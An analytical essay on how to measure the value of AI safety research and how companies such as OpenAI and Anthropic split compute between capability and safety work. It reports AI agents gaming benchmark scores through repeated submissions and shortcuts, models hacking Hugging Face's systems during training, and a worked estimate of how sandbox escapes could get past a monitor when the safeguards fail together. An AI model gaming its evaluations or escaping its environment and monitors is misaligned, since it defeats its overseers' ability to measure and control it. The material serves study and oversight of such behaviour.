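This measure comes from research on how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a stand-in for that problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a weak model in the role of the human supervisor. The procedure has three steps, shown here with invented scores:

1. A small model learns a task from correct answers and scores 60% on a test. This is the weak baseline.
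2. A larger model learns the task from the small model's answers, mistakes included, and scores 72%. This is the result.
3. Another copy of the larger model learns from the correct answers and scores 80%. This is the ceiling.

performance gap recovered = (result − weak baseline) ÷ (ceiling − weak baseline) = (72 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.6

A score of 0 means the larger model does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Burns and colleagues also tried adding a training term that makes the larger model more confident in its own predictions, which raised accuracy on most of their 22 language tasks.

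The ratio puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, but it depends on two other scores the team also produces. If poor training left the team's ceiling model at only 75%, the same 72% would give 0.8. The ratio is also more sensitive to noise when the gap between baseline and ceiling is small. With a baseline of 78% and a ceiling of 80%, one percentage point of noise in the result changes the ratio by 0.5, compared with 0.05 in the example. The ceiling also requires correct answers, which nobody will have for the superhuman tasks that motivate the research.

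Later researchers kept the formula. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows the same three steps, and in April 2026 a team at Anthropic made the measure a target for automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for better training methods for a student with 4 billion parameters and a teacher with half a billion. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning earlier methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000 in compute and model use.

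The evidence is weaker in later tests. The best method also worked on maths and coding problems, while a second method worked on maths but failed on coding. The team then tried one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was only half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the maths task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. They could also submit unlimited predictions and see the score each time. Wen and colleagues found that only a very strict limit on submissions suppressed this kind of cheating.

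### Whether a benchmark tracks general capability

A better score on a safety benchmark may show only that the model has become more capable. Ren and colleagues tested how often this happens:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including maths, medical questions and common sense.
2. They put the tests on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and it gave each model a capability score.
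3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

The Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite. If n is the number of models and d the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula without ties is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety, four of them differ by one place between the two rankings. The squared differences add up to 4, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24), or 0.8.

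The table shows some of the results. Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
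| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite a trick in the prompt | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the researchers counted anything below 0.40 as low. More capable models did worse on several other safety benchmarks, which makes scores on those benchmarks hard to improve just by training a bigger model. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the capability score with the estimated compute used to train each model.

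A project may still have improved safety even if the measure it used correlates highly with general capability. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, has a 0.96 correlation with plain accuracy across language models, so it is nearly useless for comparing their calibration. But Ren and colleagues accept that it may isolate calibration when a team compares two methods on one fixed model. A funder can therefore ask for results on the same model before and after the intervention. Ren and colleagues doubt that teams will keep to such norms once a score becomes popular, and prefer benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability.

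They also advise safety researchers to leave problems that scaling will solve and work on those that will persist. A correlation isn't enough to support this advice. Rankings show that more capable models do better, but the best model could still fail a third of the time, and scaling might fix the failures too late to prevent harm.

Later studies have made the test look less reliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. The correlation with a general-knowledge test was 0.71 when they scored accuracy on both safe and unsafe records. When they scored only the share of safe records that the model recognised, the correlation was 0.85 for the first nine models but fell to 0.16 with 20 models. R-Judge's headline score has a worse problem, because a program that always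 answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models differently. They caution that this needn't mean the benchmarks are badly built, since a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts. But some benchmarks look mislabelled. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result companies report for new models. Scoring two benchmarks with an AI judge also made their results more alike than testing the same concept did.

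The whole study took about 1,050 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s, or roughly $2,600 at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier. A funder about to spend $100,000 on compute to improve a benchmark score could easily afford to check what the benchmark measures.

Tests of what models tend to do may correlate less with general capability than tests of what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between its safety score and a popular ranking of general ability. Ren and colleagues saw a similar pattern but warn against assuming it without measurement. A benchmark can also be independent of capability and still measure safety poorly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the benchmarks it reviewed test isolated single exchanges, which are a poor guide to how an agent behaves over hours of work. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) warns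 that an average over several benchmarks can't support a claim about any one kind of safety.

### Failures removed from a model

A more direct measure is how much less often a model misbehaves after researchers change it. In March, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used this measure in *A3* to judge an automated agent that retrained models against sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. The largest experiment of this kind followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) targeted ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

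For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and shared the results with all five agents.

The score is calculated like performance gap recovered, with a perfect score as the ceiling. A method that raises a model from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. They rejected any method that significantly damaged general capability.

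They also tested whether the gains generalised. For all ten failures, the top method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and almost always reduced the failure in simulated conversations run by an auditing tool called Petri. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise.

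For a human baseline, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison, for good reasons. The humans submitted one-shot ideas and couldn't revise them after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 really closed 20% of the gap and each measurement had random error with a standard deviation of five points, the best would appear to close about 33%. The average of 6.4 hours also includes failures for which no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. For the four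 failures with a human idea that did both, the agents needed 8.6 hours.

The compute bill was small. Training the 1,601 methods the agents proposed comes to about 800 GPU-hours at 30 minutes each, or $2,000 at $2.50 an hour. H200s may cost more, and this estimate leaves out testing and the larger models. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working the full 48 hours on all ten failures would cost $9,600. A team planning similar work would need to budget more for tokens than for training.

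The number of failures removed is a closer measure of reduced risk than the number of papers, but it covers only failures that someone already knows how to test for. The paper's term "well-characterized" is therefore more accurate than the broader title of the study's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents can also game the score. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 methods as cheating, mostly because an agent resubmitted the same model to get a better score by chance.

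In one step towards adoption, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit, so the true difference may be larger.

### Quality-adjusted research years

These measures are of little use for evaluating projects that haven't started or that aim to train researchers. The Center for AI Safety therefore commissioned models that estimate benefits in quality-adjusted research years, which are years of technical safety research weighted by estimated quality. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies these models to a prize competition and two conference events, and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI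 safety research* applies them to courses, a student group and stipends.

If a course leads two people to spend three more years each on safety research, and evaluators give each year a weight of 0.5, the course has produced 3 quality-adjusted research years. Evaluators can also use this unit for compute grants. If extra GPUs make a team of four 1.5 times as fast for a year, they add the equivalent of two research years, and a funder can compare the price of the GPUs with the cost of hiring two more people.

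This measures how much research takes place, though, and the weights are largely opinion. In the online discussion of the student estimates, one participant defended weighting scientists much more heavily than PhD students, arguing that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations. Another had been able to check the models' published code for a tenfold difference in ability, and found that every such setting was equal to one.

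### An expected-value estimate

An estimate that covers the whole chain has to combine a guess for each link. Suppose a team wants to develop a way to detect deception in models. It requests 40,000 GPU-hours, worth $100,000, and needs $150,000 for salaries. The funder's best guesses, all invented here, are:

- a 20% chance that the method works
- a 30% chance that major developers adopt it if it does
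- a 40% chance that nobody else would have produced it in time
- a value of $50 million if developers use it, meaning what the funder would pay for the resulting reduction in risk

The expected value is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × $50 million, or $1.2 million. That is $4.80 per dollar of the $250,000 cost. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low and high values | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|
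| GPU-hours | 30% below or above the estimate | $5.50 to $4.30 |
| Chance that the method works | 10% to 40% | $2.40 to $9.60 |
| Chance that nobody else would have produced it | 10% to 80% | $1.20 to $9.60 |
| Chance of adoption | 5% to 60% | $0.80 to $9.60 |
| Value if adopted | $5 million to $500 million | $0.48 to $48 |

The value of adoption accounts for about 63% of the uncertainty in the project's estimated return, measured by variance on a logarithmic scale, if the inputs are independent and their ranges are equally likely to contain the true values. The number of GPU-hours accounts for less than 1%, though applicants and reviewers spend a lot of effort on it. The project returns about one cent per dollar if every probability and the value of adoption are at the low ends of their ranges, and $384 per dollar if they are all at the high ends.

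A range this wide can't show whether the project is worth funding, but it can still help the funder choose between projects. If two teams both want to detect deception, and success would be equally valuable, the $50 million value of success appears in both estimates and cancels out. The ranking then depends on the probabilities of success, about which reviewers have some evidence. The values don't cancel out when the funder compares deception research with research on biological weapons, because success in one may be worth more than success in the other.

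### Negative results, capability gains and unused findings

A project whose method fails has no value in the estimate above and would score close to zero on performance gap recovered or failures removed. But a sound negative result can save other teams from repeating the work. Suppose five teams each planned to spend $50,000 on the same idea, and three drop it after reading the result, which frees $150,000. If they spend that money on projects that return $4.80 per dollar, the failed project has produced $720,000 of value, or $2.88 for each dollar it cost.

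A negative result is useful only if it is sound, because a weak test can also produce a failure. Wen and colleagues suspect that their production trial failed because of how they extracted the model's preferences, since they tried only one simple format. That failure is not a good reason for other teams to abandon the method. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between safety scores and success at ordinary tasks after adjusting for knowledge, but with 19 models they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. A funder judging a negative result should ask how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

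Methods that also make models more capable are harder to value, because the capability gain may add risk. A funder can first try to separate the two effects. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point of capability comes with two extra points on a safety benchmark, and a new method adds three points of capability and ten of safety. Six of those ten safety points would be expected from the capability gain alone. The other four are differential progress, the part that ordinary development wouldn't have delivered. The check used by Chen and colleagues rejects methods that reduce capability but accepts those that raise it, so it doesn't separate the two effects.

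The expected-value estimate can subtract the added risk. If the funder thinks the capability gain does $20 million of harm, the value of adoption falls from $50 million to $30 million and the return from $4.80 to $2.88. But companies are more willing to adopt a method that improves their products. If the chance of adoption rises from 30% to 80%, the return becomes $7.68, higher than for the purely protective method. However, a company would probably have developed such a method itself. If the chance that nobody else would have produced it falls from 40% to 10%, the return drops to $1.92.

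The case for funding such work is strongest when companies would use the method but wouldn't develop it soon. If the funder estimates the harm at more than $50 million, wider adoption doesn't help, because each use does more harm than good. Ren and colleagues hold that safety research should be empirically separable from capability research. That is a good default for a funder with limited money, but it would exclude some methods that reduce risk overall.

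A finding that no developer adopts can have an excellent score and many citations while reducing no risk directly. The next grant should take into account why developers didn't adopt it. If the method works but needs ten times the computing at every use, the funder could pay for a version that needs less. If it works only on small models, promoting it further would be a waste. Developers may also adopt it years later, or a government may use it to test their models, so a value of zero is often too harsh. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a method is in use because companies rarely publish every method they use. A funder could ask applicants to name the likely user at the start, then ask that user a year after the project ends whether they adopted the method.

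### Whether funders should use such numbers

The main argument against these measures is that they can create false confidence. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that safety research includes many tasks without a clear test of success. Research on these tasks may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers could then release a dangerous model believing they had made it safe, because benchmark scores would not reveal the errors.

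Measures also influence which projects teams propose. If funders reward closing gaps, applicants will choose problems with a gap to close. Ren and colleagues left transparency and hidden backdoors out of their analysis because those areas lacked well-established benchmarks, and a funder that relied on scores would neglect them for the same reason.

A funder with one budget has to compare projects whether or not it writes down estimates. A committee that prefers a project on deception to one on bias has judged their value and adoption, even if only implicitly. If it writes down 30% for adoption, someone who has worked at an AI company can object that 5% is more realistic. The Center for AI Safety's estimates are meant to "support — not determine" decisions, which seems the right use for numbers this uncertain.

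The reply works better within a research area than between areas. A funder could divide its compute between areas by open judgement, with a share for problems that have no benchmark yet. It could then use the measures mainly to choose among projects with the same aim. It could also record its estimates when it makes each grant and later compare them with the results. If it gives 50 funded projects a 20% chance of success each, about ten should succeed. If only two do, its estimates were probably too high.

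## How AI companies divide compute between training and safety

Safety researchers inside an AI company ask senior managers for compute rather than answering a call for proposals. The company could also use those GPUs to train its next model, try out new methods or serve customers. Company compute budgets are far larger than those of any grant programme. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

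### Who gets the GPUs

Companies publish little about how they make these decisions. The most detailed account, Kahn's (2024) *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, comes from anonymous sources familiar with OpenAI's safety work. It reports that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request extra GPUs, which the company called "flex" compute, for new projects. Executives, including then chief technology officer Mira Murati, decided on these requests.

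This looks a little like a NAIRR allocation with supplements, but OpenAI published no criteria, and the executives who judged the requests were also responsible for launching products.

Safety teams compete for compute with other researchers as well as with large training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. The final training runs of released models made up only a minority of the $5 billion, so most of it paid for experiments and other development work. The estimate doesn't separate safety research from the rest.

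Research has a high opportunity cost because it uses compute that could serve paying customers. If a GPU-hour costs $2.50 to rent but earns $6 when it serves those customers, a safety experiment that needs a million GPU-hours costs the company $6 million in lost revenue. An experiment that might improve the next model also has to justify that loss, but managers can point to the sales a better model would bring. The main benefit of a safety experiment is preventing harm, often to people outside the company. A company that ranks requests by expected revenue will therefore give safety too little compute unless it sets some aside in advance.

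A worldwide chip shortage explains only part of this competition. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In principle, it could have rented more for its safety teams. Epoch AI expects the largest developers may use a much bigger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend on how fast manufacturers make chips, and extra chips for one team would more often have to come from another.

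### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, and gave it four years to find out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised that, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" would go towards aligning such systems. A shorter version at the top of the announcement promises the 20% "to this effort" and gives four years as the deadline for solving the problem, not as the period for using the compute.

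Leike wrote at the time that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But one of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the amount, and described several possibilities. The table shows the amount under each, assuming OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023.

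| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 |

Because the percentage applied to compute "to date", its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the total grew. In You's comparison, OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate, even the most generous reading, 20 units every year, would have fallen from 20% of the company's compute at the start to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three.

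Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year after it was formed. Half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team had never received close to 20%, and that executives routinely refused its flex requests. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The sources said that once Sutskever was gone, nobody else on the team had enough influence to secure its share of compute.

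The sources were anonymous and some may have been aggrieved, but their account fits what Leike wrote under his own name. Whether OpenAI broke the pledge is harder to establish. If the team was due 20% every year, OpenAI clearly did. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, a team with 1% in its first year was on schedule when OpenAI disbanded it. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could argue that their compute counted too. Either way, the pledge was little use as a budget if the team couldn't use it to get requests approved.

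OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly answered Leike, favouring rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. That summer, after US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its compute to safety efforts across the company.

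In 2023 OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work to make products such as ChatGPT safer. The 2024 wording of the commitment kept the 20% figure but allowed that existing work to count towards it. OpenAI appears not to have published figures that would show whether it has met either version.

### What counts as safety compute

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 40 of them to serve customers. Of the 60 left for research and training, 5 go to interpretability and 15 to alignment training, which makes its products follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The company can truthfully report that safety gets 5%, 8%, 20% or 33% of its compute, depending on whether it counts alignment training as safety and whether it includes the compute that serves customers in the total.

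| What counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of research and training |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability only | 5% | 8% |
| Interpretability and alignment training | 20% | 33% |

The argument for counting alignment training as safety compute is that a model without it would help people do harm. The argument against is that customers wouldn't pay for a model that ignores instructions, so the company would do most of this training anyway. A funder interested in counterfactual value would count only the training the company does beyond what its sales require, and nobody outside the company can measure that.

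Romeo Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose counting any work that makes models more capable as capabilities compute, even if it also improves safety. Under this rule, most of the 15 units would probably count as capabilities compute. The rule makes it harder for a company to relabel ordinary research as safety work, but it gives no credit for a project that greatly improves safety and slightly improves the product.

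### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Aditya Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents.

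Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work if that compute advanced safety and capability equally. This is a point in the figures' favour, but they cover only a single week, and a large training run can change safety's share without any change in safety research. For example, if safety experiments use 6 units of compute a week and everything else uses 94, safety's share is 6%. If a training run then ends and everything else drops to 44 units, the share rises to 12%.

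News reports also describe such figures in ways that change their meaning. Soni describes 6% of research compute going to safety work. Shirin Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources going to "safety monitoring". Monitoring usually means checking what models and agents do while they work, rather than doing research. The two percentages are also shares of different totals. If research takes half of Anthropic's compute, 6% of research compute is 3% of the company's compute.

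Before this, outsiders had to rely on vaguer statements. Even that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, which readers may or may not have taken to mean six per cent. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear to have published no comparable share of compute.

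### Counting safety staff

Outsiders who lack compute figures have tried counting safety staff instead. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had 373 full-time safety staff, according to a 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. That is about 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work. It included some people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and people who report security flaws for a reward. These choices should raise the count, but a search of public profiles will also miss people. For example, someone who trains models to refuse dangerous requests may never use the word "safety" online.

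OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low. Anthropic said its safety work was part of all its key teams, and that a count of 119 "materially understates" how many of its staff work to reduce risks from advanced AI. None of the three supplied a better number, and xAI did not reply. The objection is reasonable, but the true share would still be under 7% even if Glass.ai missed half the safety staff.

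Staff numbers are a poor guide to compute. Ten interpretability researchers might use 50,000 GPU-hours in a quarter, while ten people working on a new training method use 5 million. A company could double its safety staff without giving them any more GPUs. Compute figures can also understate safety work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic points out that some safety research relies more on people than on compute. Publishing both staff and compute figures would help.

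AI agents make staff counts based on LinkedIn profiles even less informative, because those counts leave agents out. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. If a company assigns most of its agents to capability research, the balance of its research could change while its staff list stays the same.

### Checking a company's figures

Dean and Larsen describe how an outsider could check a reported share:

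1. The company logs every job with its GPU-hours. For research, the log also records the owner, the chips, the code and the data, and links the job to any agent that started it.
2. People and AI systems classify each job, convert the hours on different chips to one unit, and estimate how much hardware sat idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capabilities work.
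4. An outside auditor checks the result.

An invented company illustrates the method. It uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research, which counts as safety, 4% for programs that check for misuse, and 21% for serving customers. The remaining 7% is idle. About a tenth of the compute that serves customers also supplies training data. The safety share is 4% of all compute, or about 6% of research compute. Counting the misuse checks raises it to 8% of all compute.

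Projects that use more compute are more likely to appear in the random sample. If a company has mislabelled capabilities work that makes up 10% of its non-capabilities research, the chance that at least one of 30 sampled descriptions comes from that work is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If it has mislabelled only 2%, the chance is 45%. But someone still has to recognise the mislabelled project from its description, and the company has a strong incentive to make the description fit the label.

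Dean and Larsen don't consider this basic version strong enough to verify a slowdown. A company could run capabilities research on someone else's machines, and its executives could lie. With further measures, they think an auditor could keep the error to around 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, it is accurate enough to check whether capabilities research has fallen from 66% to 20%, but not whether safety research has risen from 4% to 5%.

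Companies also have reasons to keep some details private. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defending the decision to redact what drives the company's faster progress. He called the information commercially sensitive and said it could give others a roadmap for going faster. Broad compute shares reveal much less than that, so this isn't a good reason to withhold them from the public. But probably only an auditor should see the job logs.

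### A minimum share for safety

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

To give safety a third of its research compute, Anthropic would have to raise the share more than fivefold from 6%. If half of its spending in the third quarter of 2026 went to research, 6% was about $300 million and a third would have been about $1.7 billion. Even $300 million is several times the £27 million the Alignment Project had for its whole first round.

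Safety's share of a company's research budget can differ from its share of compute. For example, if a company spends a third of its research budget on salaries and the rest on compute, and safety gets 15% of the salary spending and 6% of the compute, then safety research gets 9% of the budget.

A guaranteed minimum of compute would have helped the Superalignment team, which had to ask the same executives for compute every quarter and between quarters. A team that knows a year ahead how many compute hours it will have can plan a long experiment and doesn't need a famous co-founder to argue for it.

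One objection is that companies would meet the minimum by relabeling existing work. The company with 100 units in the example above could already report a third of its research compute as safety by counting its alignment training, and so meet the target without running any new experiments. Bengio's proposal therefore depends on a strict definition of safety research. But a third would be a far more demanding target under Dean and Larsen's definition, which excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities.

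Safety teams may also be unable to use so much compute. The interpretability team described earlier seldom waits for compute, so even unlimited GPUs would make it at most 1.25 times as fast. If managers suddenly gave such a team five times the hours, it might run larger experiments than its questions require. A company could avoid this by reserving the hours for safety teams and letting them release what they can't use while it hires more people. It should publish the hours released, because otherwise nobody could tell a quiet refusal to hire from a lack of good ideas.

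### Moving compute away from risky research

A minimum share of compute for safety applies all the time, but the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes shifting resources only once AI research becomes dangerous. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that the government first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company's research crosses one, incentives would encourage the company to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

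A company could comply with a limit on capabilities research without giving its safety teams much more compute, because it could use the freed compute to serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that slows down, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Customers therefore get about 70% of the freed compute. A company would find this much easier to accept than a required minimum for safety, because serving customers brings in revenue. It would still reduce risk if the main danger comes from the research that was cut.

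Setting the threshold is difficult. OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, according to the blogger thezvi. A base model has been trained only to predict text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. Perplexity equals e raised to the power of the loss, so the predicted fall in loss from 2.17 to 2.04 in the earlier scaling example would lower it from about 8.8 to 7.7. It takes little compute to measure and is hard to dispute. But reinforcement learning happens after base training and can make a model much better at research without changing the base model, so a perplexity threshold could miss the danger that the Institute for Progress has in mind.

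Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They worry that governments would implement the rules badly or concentrate power in a few companies, so they recommend preparations that would be useful even if the risks turn out to be small. They want companies to share more about their research voluntarily, and would legally require them to disclose only how they manage risks. But without audited compute figures, a government would have trouble telling whether a company had moved its resources or only renamed its projects.

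### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI argued that frontier reinforcement learning runs should need a safety case. This condition doesn't depend on how a company divides its compute, so a company that gave safety 5% could meet it while one that gave 30% could fail.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Shaun Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about development, including training and fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a narrower scope, covering models the company has deployed externally and, for some risks, models it uses internally.

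Training should have its own check because an assessment just before release comes too late to prevent harm done during training. A model in reinforcement learning may run programs and use tools thousands of times a day, long before anyone considers releasing it. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after discovering that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

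A convincing safety case for a reinforcement learning run would probably need at least the following evidence:

- a forecast of what the model will be able to do by the end, and tests during the run that show whether the forecast holds
- a search of the training tasks for ways to earn a high score by cheating
- attempts by people and other models to break out of the isolated training environment
- the share of planted attacks that the monitoring system catches
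- protection against theft of the model's parameters
- a rule for stopping the run, and a named person with the authority to apply it

Planted attacks are important because a record of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful actions a monitor missed. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic's monitor blocked over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions the company's agents made, or about one in 47,000. Those blocks show that the monitor was working, but not how much it missed.

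Suppose a run includes 10 million attempts at tasks, and the model tries to reach an outside system in one of every 100,000, or 100 in total. If the isolated environment stops 99% of these escape attempts and the monitor catches 95% of the rest, the expected number of undetected escapes is 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05. That is about a 5% chance of an undetected escape during the run, which a regulator might well consider too high.

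The calculation also assumes the two safeguards fail independently. If the method a model uses to escape the environment also hides it from the monitor, the expected number is 1 instead of 0.05. The team should therefore test the safeguards together. It should also assume the true detection rate is lower than the measured one, because the model may find an attack that nobody thought to plant.

The safety team would have a much stronger claim to compute for all this testing. A request for GPUs to test the monitor would no longer compete with the next training run, because the run couldn't start without the test. But research with no immediate link to a run, such as most interpretability work, could lose compute to tests that the company needs for approval.

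### Amodei's second essay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlines legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Companies would have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Regulators could block either step, according to Barkha Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. One possible speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

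Some critics think this is far too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei answers such demands by arguing that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports risk assessments but asks who would audit them and who would decide whether they were good enough. He doubts that anyone could write requirements that a determined company couldn't game. He also complains that companies haven't given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. The same objections apply to a safety case. If the company chooses the tests, writes the argument and judges the result, the safety case adds little beyond paperwork. It would be much more useful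 if an evaluator could choose some of the planted attacks.

Anthropic has also acted on its own, delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others, some senior. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, so the latest transfers alone would nearly double that number, although many of the new projects concern security and monitoring.

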